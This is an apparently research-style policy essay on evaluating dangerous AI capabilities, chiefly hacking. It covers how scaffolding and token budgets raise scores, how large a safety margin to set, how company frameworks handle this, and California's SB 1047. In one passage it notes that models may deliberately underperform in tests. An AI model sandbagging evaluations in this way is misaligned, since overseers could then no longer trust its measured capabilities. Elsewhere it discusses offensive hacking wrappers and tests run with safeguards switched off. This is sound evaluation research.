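GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranks below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, and they scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

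Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this blind spot from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (margin of error 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading private models, especially if a limit on perplexity pushed their developers to improve them in other ways. Kaplan expects that a limit would do this, and worries that developers would turn to reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

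These gains come mostly from further training, which changes the weights. Perplexity also misses the effect of wrappers entirely, because it stays the same whatever software people later build around the model. No measurement of GPT-6 Astra's pretraining could have revealed the gap between its scores in the two ARC-AGI-3 wrappers.

Developers could also manipulate the figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick at once but might miss subtler ones, so Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. With that further training, the test would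 need elicitation after all.

Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses. The proposal is meant to slow the whole field down, and a rough measure may be good enough for that. Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits. But perplexity is very weak evidence of whether a particular model is safe to release.

### The developer's own product

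Testing a model in the wrapper that the developer will ship is a good way to learn what the product does when ordinary customers use it. This suits a homework helper for children, where the main concern is how the product treats the child using it. It is a poor test of hacking ability, because a hacker can pick a different wrapper. It also gives developers a reason to hold features back until after the test. If the company in the invented case added a tool for running code a month after release, its product could cross the threshold with the weights unchanged.

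Developers often look for the best setup when a high score helps them. OpenAI publicly explained that changing two settings had tripled its model's score on ARC-AGI-3. A regulator could therefore require tests for dangerous abilities to use a setup at least as capable as the one behind the developer's advertised scores. This rule would be easy to enforce and would prevent the most obvious form of gaming, though it would not identify the best possible wrapper.

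### The strongest wrapper available

The strongest available wrapper varies with the model and the task, so testers can't tell which one it is without trying several. In practice, the standard of testing with the strongest available wrapper means testing with the strongest one they tried.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that even a thorough search of this kind cannot show that a model lacks an ability. When a model completes a task, it certainly can do at least that much, so testing gives a lower bound. When it fails, a different wrapper, more fine-tuning or a new way of using the model might have succeeded. In the earlier notation,

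S(M, H₀, b₀) ≤ max S(M, H, b)

where the maximum runs over every possible wrapper and budget. If the left side reaches the threshold, so does the right. If the left side falls short, the right side could still be anywhere above it. Each extra wrapper can raise the lower bound, but there is no principled way to tell when it has reached the maximum.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a set of hacking problems called CyberSecEval 2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. In a new wrapper from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Treating the 5% as an upper limit would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of 20.

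The argument is sound as a matter of proof, but it needs qualifying as a claim about evidence, because how much a failed search for a better wrapper shows depends on how hard people searched. A tester who has tried one plain prompt has learned very little, but one who has tried ten good wrappers, raised the budget until the scores levelled off and checked the logs for missing information has a fair reason to doubt that the next wrapper will make a large difference. METR's unsuccessful attempts to beat its own wrappers with Claude Code and Codex are evidence of this kind. Such results don't rule out a better wrapper based on a new idea, and Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody should treat them as a guarantee. Models may also underperform on purpose, in which case a better wrapper might not raise the score at all.

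Assessments can still give two kinds of practical assurance. The first is a lower bound: safeguards must at least cope with whatever the model has already done. The second is evidence that a model is unlikely to help a given group of attackers, provided the testers are better than those attackers at getting results from it. Testers can gain this advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. They lose it if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then do the same.

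Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, whose abilities are secret. They add that a sophisticated attacker might do the work without AI, unless the model offered something new or made an attack much cheaper.

### A defined adversary

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes in four steps how an assurance about attackers would work. The developer picks a measure of harm, such as the number of successful break-ins a month. It then builds test tasks that resemble the real ones, gets the best performance it can on them, and uses the results to estimate a limit on the harm.

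In the third step, a team of testers takes the place of the attackers. Redwood calls such a team a "bounding adversary" if it is at least as dangerous as the people it represents. Suppose the testers' best score is R and the threshold is T. The reasoning is then

best(a, 0) ≤ R and R < T, therefore best(a, 0) < T

where best(a, 0) is the highest score that attacker a could reach at the time of the test. The testers measure R. The claim that the attackers could do no better rests on a comparison of labour and skill. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. There are more contractors than there are likely to be terrorists of this kind, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

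Barnett and Thiergart disagree with Redwood mostly about how much confidence current testing deserves. They think it very probably misses important abilities. Redwood defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound, but only for particular people using a particular system at a particular time. Barnett and Thiergart accept this limited kind of assurance in principle, though they deny that testing can find the most a model could ever do for anyone.

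The comparison fails for an adversary as large as the whole machine-learning research community. For an open-weight model, that community includes everyone who might invent a better wrapper or training method in the years after release. A team of 100 cannot match the community in numbers, time or variety of ideas, and cannot use a method that nobody has yet discovered. Redwood concludes that a developer probably cannot build a bounding adversary for this group.

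However, the team doesn't have to beat the whole community to stand in for a lone terrorist. Most such attackers would rely on published methods, which the testers can read too. If the testers repeat their tests as new methods appear, they can stay ahead of the attackers without predicting those methods. This works as long as the developer keeps the weights on secure servers and can respond to a worse result. With an open-weight model, a repeat test can reveal the problem, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

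The comparison depends on time as well as headcount. A hundred testers who work for one month put in 100 person-months. Ten attackers who each spend two years put in 240, although they would probably duplicate much of each other's work. A lone attacker can also now have a coding agent search for better wrappers overnight, so the testers would need at least as much computing power for their own search.

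The result also depends on how the assessment describes the adversary. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists three things that vary between malicious actors: their skill at getting good performance from a model, their knowledge of the subject, and their computing resources. If an assessment states all three, outsiders can challenge the description. An assessment that mentions only "a low-resource attacker" lets the developer assume a very weak one.

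### A wrapper nobody has built

Attackers may eventually have wrappers that don't exist on release day. Testers cannot run these, but they can imitate some of what a better wrapper would do. They can allow many attempts and count any success, or have the developer's most capable unreleased model write the wrapper. They can also supply a missing piece by hand. For example, if an agent fails because it never finds a certain document, the testers can give it the document and see whether it then completes the task. Success would show that the model needs only a better search tool, which somebody may well build, while failure would suggest that finding the document was not the only obstacle.

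AISI considers experiments like these a promising, low-cost way to forecast future abilities and says it remains interested in this area. But if testers supply enough hints by hand, they are solving the task themselves, and the model appears to have an ability that no wrapper could give it. Recording every hint would let others judge whether software could plausibly have provided it.

### What evaluators and developers do now

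Current practice varies with the purpose of the test, even within one organization. AISI uses a simple wrapper and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time. It acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do, but without the limit they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. In its simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving with more.

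The difference in budgets matters because longer tasks take disproportionately more tokens. According to The Decoder, AISI found a consistent relationship between task length and token use across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes an expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. On these rough figures, doubling the length of a task roughly triples the tokens needed. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, and a failure may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. In AISI's trials, about 8% of the tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

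AISI also has a checklist for these experiments. Researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot study, fix major failures in the wrapper and make sure the agent can use its tools properly. They report which attempts helped and which didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones. The checklist makes a search more reliable, but researchers can't use it to decide when to stop.

AISI switched off the models' own safeguards for its latest tests, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The tests used a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results show what the weights can do, which is the right thing to measure when the concern is an attacker who steals the weights or gets around the safeguards. They do not show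 how easily a customer could repeat the attack, because public users would face the safeguards.

METR matches its own general wrappers to each model. This brings it closer to the strongest available wrapper than AISI's simple setup does, but METR doesn't model any particular attacker.

Google DeepMind's stated principle is to measure what a motivated bad actor could achieve, which is close to the defined-adversary standard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar idea. OpenAI's perplexity proposal would add a measure with no wrapper at all. Anthropic, according to oaoage, prefers a combination of measures of general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. None of these positions specifies which wrapper to use or how many tokens to allow, so two developers could follow the same principle and report quite different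 scores for equally capable models.

### Objections to testing with strong wrappers

A high score in a strong wrapper may reflect the work of the engineers who built it more than the ability of the model. In the experiment with wrappers for GPT-5.4-mini, some of the software answered questions by fixed rules, and two models of different strength ended up with nearly the same score. Assessors can check for this by running an older, widely available model in the same wrapper. If the older model does just as well, restricting the new one would achieve little, and the authorities would do better to prepare for the attack. If it does much worse, the new model itself is making a real difference.

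Cost is a more serious problem for long tasks than for short ones. Even ten times the two to three engineer-weeks that METR spent on tuning would occupy one engineer for only about half a year. The runs can also be affordable. AISI put the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in the Zero Energy test at $168. But if a week-long task took a billion tokens at a hypothetical price of $1 per million, attempting a hundred such tasks ten times each would cost $1 million for a single wrapper.

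Testers can save money by comparing many wrappers on short tasks and using the full budget only for the best few. But some features of a wrapper, such as good summaries of old work, only begin to matter late in a long task, so at least one finalist should be a wrapper designed for long runs, even if it didn't stand out on the short tasks. A small company with a weak model could reasonably skip the expensive stage if an older model that passed it was clearly more capable in the same standard wrapper.

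The strongest objection is that assessments could spread dangerous tools. Publishing an excellent hacking wrapper built for a test would help attackers, and testers would lose the advantage that Barnett and Thiergart consider essential. Testers can reduce the risk by publishing the score, the budget and a general description while keeping the code private, or by sharing the code only with other government institutes. Outsiders would then find the result harder to check, and private code can leak, as Claude Code's did. Some loss of openness is probably worth accepting for hacking wrappers, but secrecy would achieve little for ordinary coding or research agents, where good wrappers are already public.

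### Reporting two scores

Results are hard to compare if each model is tested with its own best wrapper. AISI chose its simple wrapper and low token limit partly to avoid this problem, but the resulting scores are too low. Testers can avoid choosing between the two approaches by reporting two scores, as ARC Prize now does for its games. They would compare models using scores from a standard wrapper and budget, and use the best score they could get from a model to decide whether it had reached the threshold.

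The difference between the two scores helps testers judge whether to try more wrappers. In the invented case, if the company's model solved 55 exercises in the standard loop and 57 in the best of ten other wrappers, the testers could be fairly confident that one more wrapper of the same kind would add little. If it solved 80 in the best one, the standard loop would be missing something important, and the testers would have good reason to keep looking for better ones.

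The best score from several wrappers tends to be too high because choosing the highest score favors wrappers that got lucky. Suppose ten wrappers are equally good and each would solve 40% of tasks in the long run. On a test of 100 tasks, chance typically moves a score by about 5 points either way. If the ten results vary independently, the highest will average about 47% or 48%. In practice the effect would be somewhat smaller, because all ten wrappers face the same tasks. Testers can correct for it by running the winning wrapper again on new tasks and reporting the second result.

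A developer could also influence the best score by deciding when to stop searching for better wrappers. Its team may search less hard as scores approach the threshold, because the company would prefer a low score. An outside body could fix the number of wrappers, the working time and the token budget before the test begins, or do part of the search itself. The report should state how much searching was done and whether scores were still rising at the end. If the threshold is 40%, a best score of 35% after three months of work is much stronger evidence that the model will stay below it than the same score after an afternoon.

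## How large a margin to leave for future gains

A rule can allow for later wrappers by requiring safeguards once a model's score comes within a set distance of the threshold, called the safety margin. To set the margin, a rule-maker has to choose a unit for measuring gains, estimate how large later gains might be for a given period and attacker's budget, and decide what chance of crossing the threshold is acceptable.

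### Points and log-odds

In a hypothetical case, a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks in the best wrapper its testers could find, and safeguards become mandatory at 60%. The testers consider gains of 8, 14 and 28 points from future wrappers. These sizes are realistic, because METR added 8 points to GPT-4's score by improving its wrapper, and Claude Opus 4.7's scores in Starace's wrappers were somewhere between 14 and 28 points apart.

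| Later gain | New score | Reaches 60%? | Same gain in log-odds | Where that shift takes a model that starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 48% | No | 0.33 | 13% |
| 14 points | 54% | No | 0.57 | 16% |
| 28 points | 68% | Yes | 1.16 | 26% |

Only the largest gain crosses the threshold, so the decision depends on how likely that gain is.

The last two columns use log-odds, a scale that allows for the fact that scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the gain from p₀ to p₁ is

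Δ = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Going from 40% to 68% raises the odds from 0.67 to 2.13, a factor of about 3.2, which is a gain of 1.16 in log-odds. A model that starts at 10% has odds of 0.11, and multiplying these by 3.2 gives 0.35, or a score of 26%. Adding 28 points instead gives 38%. With a threshold of 30%, the weaker model would therefore stay below it if the testers carried the gain over in log-odds, but exceed it if they carried the gain over in points.

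Log-odds make sense when a better wrapper makes the model somewhat more reliable on all kinds of tasks, but they work badly when the old wrapper lacked something essential. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows was a shift of 3.8 in log-odds. The same shift would take the model in the invented case from 40% to 97%. Log-odds are also undefined at a score of 0%.

### Task length and training compute

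A margin in task length is easier to connect to real harm, because people can picture what an attacker could do with an agent that handles day-long jobs. In an example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy, METR (2024) sorts tasks into levels, each with tasks about four times as long as the level below. Testers average the success rates within each level and add the averages to get L. The model's score in hours is then

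H = 4^L / 60

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none above them, has an L of 3.34 and an H of about 1.7 hours. Raising L by 0.5 doubles H wherever the model starts, so a margin of "two doublings" means the same for a weak model as for a strong one. But METR concedes that the time a person needs for a task is not a great measure of how hard it is for a model, and that nobody had checked whether the score rises smoothly as models improve.

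Testers can also use compute-equivalent gain, described earlier. To compare it with a threshold, they have to convert it back into points, which requires estimating how much the score on that test rises with extra training compute.

### Estimating what later wrappers will add

Differences between today's wrappers do not predict how much better tomorrow's will be. Suppose three wrappers score 40%, 54% and 68% with the same model today, and the best wrapper available next year scores 70%. Today's best and worst differ by 28 points, but a tester who used the best one needed a margin of only 2 points. If all three had scored 40% and a new tool then raised the score to 70%, today's gap would have been zero and the later gain 30 points. Starace's 28-point gap can therefore illustrate a large gain, but it is not evidence of how likely one is.

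METR ran its GPT-4 experiment partly to inform safety margins. The experiment comes closer to what a forecast needs, but it gives only one figure for one model.

The gain seen in one earlier model is weak evidence for setting a margin. If two models are comparable, each is equally likely to have the larger gain, so the chance that the second will gain more than the first is one in two. With nine earlier models, the chance that a tenth would gain more than all of them is one in ten, so the largest of the nine gains would be a reasonable margin for anyone willing to accept a 10% risk. For a 1% risk, testers would need 99 earlier models.

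Even nine would help only if the new model resembled the old ones, and both training and wrapper design are changing quickly. For now, the estimate has to come mostly from expert judgement, and its range should be wide.

The margin also has to cover error in the test itself. In the invented case, suppose the testers expect later wrappers to add 10 points, with a standard deviation of 6, and that both the gain and the test error follow a bell curve. If the score of 40% were exact, the chance of reaching 60% would be about 5%. With a test of 100 tasks, the score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the chance rises to 10%. With 400 tasks, it would be 6%. More tasks can therefore justify a smaller margin even if the testers learn nothing more about future wrappers.

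METR's protocol has a related rule for safety arguments that depend on 95% confidence. If the margin of error around a score includes the threshold, testers must either rerun the tasks until it no longer does, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold.

### Fixing the period and the budget

A forecast of gains needs an end date. For a model on the developer's own servers, the margin has to cover gains made before the next test and while the developer puts new safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, which the developer cannot withdraw, the forecast has to cover a much longer period.

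The test budget should match what the people the rule is meant to stop would spend. METR's protocol allows an agent to spend at least twice what it would cost to pay a person for the same task. That is a sensible minimum for judging whether an agent could replace hired help, but a criminal gang might pay far more for access to a bank's systems. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos counted only techniques that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and make the model at most 100 times as expensive to run. They call these limits very arbitrary and say that the right figure depends on the threat.

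A budget in dollars is better than one in tokens because token prices fall. If testers expect $1,000 to buy four times as many tokens in two years, they can spend $4,000 on today's test and measure what the extra tokens achieve instead of forecasting it. The margin then has to cover only new wrappers and any error in the price forecast.

### When to restrict a model

Let p be the probability that the model crosses the threshold within the period, for the chosen attacker and budget. A restriction that turns out to be needless causes a loss L_false, and a missed danger causes a loss L_miss. Restricting the model has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and leaving it unrestricted has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Restriction is the better choice when

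p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In the invented case, testers should restrict the model if they gave the 28-point gain a 15% chance, but not if they gave it 5%.

The rule also gives the size of the margin. With a cutoff of 10%, the margin is the gain that later wrappers have only a 10% chance of exceeding. The margin should therefore be larger than the average gain but smaller than the largest gain anyone can imagine.

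L_miss should include only harm that the restriction would have prevented. If criminals could easily switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, restricting this one would achieve little. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the abilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors in deciding whether a release is acceptable. This argument holds for a single model, but if every developer uses it, each can point to the others and none will add safeguards.

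The less harm a safeguard does when it isn't needed, the lower its cutoff should be. If needless monitoring of suspicious requests does 1/99 as much harm as missing a dangerous model, the cutoff is 1%. If withholding a harmless model does a quarter as much harm as a miss, the cutoff is 20%. A model with a 15% chance of crossing the danger threshold should then be monitored but still go on sale. METR suggests that the first response to a worrying score should often be to pause and design better tests, which is less burdensome than guarding against a danger that may not exist. But it warns that developers would be under pressure to design the new tests to get the result they want.

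The cutoff for a catastrophe would be much lower than 10%. METR's example of a risk tolerance is a 1% chance that a developer ever causes a catastrophe, which may mean less than 0.1% for each of the next few increases in scale. A model could cross a threshold without causing a catastrophe. If one crossing in 20 led to a catastrophe, a 0.1% limit on the chance of catastrophe would allow a 2% chance of crossing. By the earlier calculation, setting a margin for that 2% chance from past cases alone would take 49 comparable models.

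### Who bears each loss

A needless restriction loses the developer sales and deprives its customers of a useful product. If the model is good at hacking, those customers include security teams that want to find flaws before criminals do, so restricting it can also lead to break-ins. Some precautions also require more computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

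Most of the loss from a missed danger falls on outsiders, such as a hospital that loses access to its records in an attack. The developer may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but it is unlikely to bear the full loss. Suppose society loses 1 unit from a needless restriction and 9 from a missed danger, and the developer bears half of the first loss and a ninth of the second. The developer then loses 0.5 and 1, so it would restrict a model only if the probability of danger exceeded 33%, while the cutoff for society is 10%. Even if it estimated every probability correctly, it would release some models that carry more than three times the risk society should accept.

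A regulator may set too large a margin, since people will blame it for an attack it failed to prevent, but few will notice a software flaw that went unrepaired because a model was unavailable. If whoever sets the margin published the ratio they assumed between these two kinds of loss, others could object to it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. If that is right, society loses as well as the company when a careful company holds back alone. But Anthropic gains from continuing, so others should check whether its competitors would carry on if it paused.

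### A margin worked out by METR

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, is one of the few that give a margin for future gains in numbers. METR examined whether OpenAI could, over the next six months, develop AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold or that can survive without human help. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an error range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

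To project it forward, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get many plausible pairs of present ability and growth rate. It started each projection about two months in the past, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model in-house before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what either danger requires, so it rated the risk low.

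The upper projection was about five times the measured horizon. Much of that margin came from uncertainty about the model's ability at the time, since the top of the range for the measured horizon was already more than twice the central estimate. If METR's 20-hour limit were a legal threshold, restricting any model with more than a 2.5% chance of exceeding it would be appropriate if missing a dangerous model were 39 times as bad as restricting a safe one.

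The true risk of exceeding the projection was higher than 2.5%, because METR assumed that no breakthrough or unusually large training run would break the trend. METR's tasks may also have been too short to confirm results near 20 hours. When METR gave an imaginary agent the best result any real agent had achieved on each task, that agent's horizon was only about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours without tasks that seemed faulty.

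The growth rate came from successive OpenAI models, so it includes gains from new training as well as better wrappers. It would probably be too high for a model whose weights stay fixed. METR could use the same method for wrappers alone if it had scores for one model in each year's best wrapper.

### The forecast for SaferAI

Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate the trend for a fixed model directly. They did this for SaferAI, an organization that assesses the risks of advanced AI, which needed to know how dangerous a published or stolen model might become as people improved the software around it. They estimate that enhancements after training add about one order of magnitude of compute-equivalent gain a year, as if the model's training compute were multiplied by ten each year.

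They started with 19 techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023, mostly from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, and adjusted each gain to suit an imaginary average task. For example, they cut WebGPT's gain of 20 on question answering to 8 because WebGPT helps less with other work. They also reduced gains from overlapping techniques. They valued the earlier scaffolding methods together at 7 and LATS at 20, but combined them as 7^0.4 × 20, or about 44, instead of multiplying them to get 140.

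To combine the five categories of technique, they sorted the category gains from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the last:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

The category totals for October 2023 are 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total of about 45,000, whereas multiplying them would give nearly 900 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the exponents, and Lifland and colleagues chose the constant 0.6 by judgement. With constants from 0.3 to 0.8, the trend ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year.

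They also found a reason to doubt their guesses about overlap. They had expected LATS to make ReAct almost redundant, but on HotpotQA they estimated a gain of about 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and 1,800 for the two together, so the gains multiplied in full.

The trend is probably too high for wrappers on a fixed budget, because it includes fine-tuning and the newer techniques use more computing. The gain from scaffolding alone rose from 2 to 44 in 15 months, but the forecast's estimate for LATS is about 160 times the running cost of a plain prompt, above its limit of 100. Researchers also tend to publish a technique's results on the tests where it does best. On the other hand, the list leaves out techniques whose gains Lifland and colleagues could not find or measure. They expected these biases to roughly cancel out but had no data to show it.

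The underlying studies used different models, so nobody tracked a single model's improvement across them. Developers have since built several of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into training. A new model's first test score already includes those gains, so adding them would count them twice.

The forecast can still show how much the length of the period matters. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on the invented hacking test, the range of 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude means a gain of 6 to 16 points a year. The model that scored 40% would reach 46% to 56% after one year and 52% to 72% after two, so it would stay below 60% in the first year but could cross it in the second. These figures shouldn't be used to set a real margin. Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the central number too seriously and recommend experiments that hold the model fixed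 and measure performance directly.

### Buffers in company policies

Two leading developers once had numerical buffers. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer and for using 1% of compute on elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced both with general requirements to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the exact buffer needed. It also began allowing six months of accumulated enhancements between full assessments, up from three, because testing so often had left too little time to test thoroughly.

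The 2024 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a similar buffer. Google planned to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines computing power, model size, data and better algorithms. The warning tests were meant to trigger before a model came within one testing interval of a dangerous level. A footnote counted any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding as part of a model's capabilities. *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* noted that the testing schedule was an "aim" and not a commitment.

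At the rate in the SaferAI forecast, enhancements alone would use up a sixfold buffer in about nine months, or six to 16 months across the forecast's range. That rate may well be too high, but the buffer also had to cover larger training runs.

None of the current policies gives a figure:

| Company and policy | Allowance for later gains | What the company decides case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months that cover all its public models | Whether the argument for safety is strong enough |
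| Google, April 2026 | "Alert thresholds" meant to go off before a model could reach a critical level | How wide the buffer is and when to change it |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "Appropriate safety margins", with a single round of elicitation treated as a lower bound | How wide the margins are and what counts as ruling out a danger |

Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than a fixed distance from a threshold. Such an argument can account for new wrappers that a fixed number would miss, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has met its standard. The policy is also less definite about what happens if the company falls short. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.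 Anthropic now says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Google comes closest to a margin in the sense used here. It tests with the scaffolding and computing it considers appropriate to the threat, and it accepts the need for caution because others may put much more effort into elicitation. But Google may move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Sometimes this will be the right correction to a test that was too sensitive. Without a published size for the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level, outsiders cannot tell whether Google moved the threshold for that reason or for convenience.

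OpenAI's standard could be the strictest, depending on how the company applies it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU's code of practice, which requires safety margins, describes treating some models as over a threshold because OpenAI could not rule out that they had reached it. Taken literally, this means a model fails unless the probability that it has reached the threshold is near zero. Almost any capable model would then fail, since no finite set of tests can rule out a better wrapper. OpenAI must therefore accept some level of doubt, but it does not publish that level.

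On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did, given "the right tools and access". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it, so a margin for that threshold has to take effect before training ends. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, so a future version could state how much doubt is enough to require safeguards.

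### Whether every model eventually fails

Critics can object that every model would fail an assessment based on a forecast with no end date, which would make the assessment useless. Given enough years, someone may find a wrapper that takes any model over any threshold.

The objection is right about some forecasts. If a model that has not yet crossed the threshold has a 4% chance of doing so each year, the chance that it crosses within T years is 1 − 0.96^T. That is 2% after six months, 8% after two years, 12% after three and 34% after ten, and it approaches 100% as T grows. With a cutoff of 10%, the model passes if the forecast covers two years but fails if it covers three.

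A fixed period solves the problem for a model on the developer's servers. A developer that tests every six months only has to show that the model is unlikely to cross the threshold before the next test. The risk over ten years remains, but the developer can add safeguards when it sees the score approaching the threshold.

Developers have no such second chance with an open-weight model, but its gains from later enhancements probably have a limit. Lifland and colleagues point out that no enhancement could practically make GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. A very weak model could therefore pass an assessment even if it allowed for gains over a long period. If a wrapper got around the limit by handling the hard parts of an attack without the old model, restricting that model would not stop the attack.

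The harm from missing a crossing also changes over time. If attackers will have much better open-weight models within three years, a crossing in the tenth year adds little harm, and the period can end when the old model stops making a difference. A rule-maker should be cautious about assuming an early date, because the better models may have safeguards that the old one lacks. For an open-weight model close to a threshold, a period of several years may well push the chance of crossing it above the cutoff. That would be a sound reason to keep the model's weights private, but it would not imply that every other model fails too.

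## What laws and official guidance require of capability tests

No American or European law now in force specifies which wrapper developers must use in a capability test, or how much margin they must leave for future wrappers. The most detailed rules are in a voluntary European code, which calls for such a margin but gives no figure. A California bill that nearly became law in 2024 originally included a similar requirement, but it was removed in committee.

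### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The March 20 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and any other model likely to perform about as well. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes its central test. Before training a covered model, a developer had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could make one only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, "accounting for a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications".

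A hazardous capability was one that could enable very serious harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after third-party experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model.

The bill therefore came close to the defined-adversary standard described earlier. It set the relevant skill level as that of outside experts but did not limit their number, budget or time. It also set no end date for "the possibility" of modifications, so almost any capable model would have failed the test if it were read literally. The word "reasonable" softened the test, but a court would have had to decide by how much.

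A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it protected the weights, included a way to shut the model down and wrote a safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model and reconsider whether it could make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

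### Objections to the early text

By June the determination had a new name, the "limited duty exemption", but developers still had to decide on it before training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which objected that this was a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer has to train a model in order to test it, but could not train it without first showing that it was safe.

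The Chamber was right that nobody can test a model that does not exist, but it wrongly concluded that the bill would stop all training of frontier models. A developer without the exemption could still train under the safeguards. An exemption before training would mainly have suited models that developers expected to be weaker than ones already known to be safe.

Critics also argued that it made little sense to blame the original developer of a harmless open-weight model if another company trained it for longer than the developer had and the result was dangerous. The bill's drafters responded by adding a threshold for fine-tuning. In the June version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new model. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible.

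For the smallest covered model, the fine-tuning limit was 30% of the original training compute, and the Assembly committee doubted that any developer could vouch for everything others might do with that much compute. It noted that GPT-4's training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, whereas OpenAI reported changes in its models' behavior after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, or one for every 65 million used to train GPT-4. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since a change in behavior is usually far from a dangerous new ability. The bill had no equivalent limit for wrappers, so a copy of the model combined with other software still counted as a derivative of the original, however much work had gone into the software.

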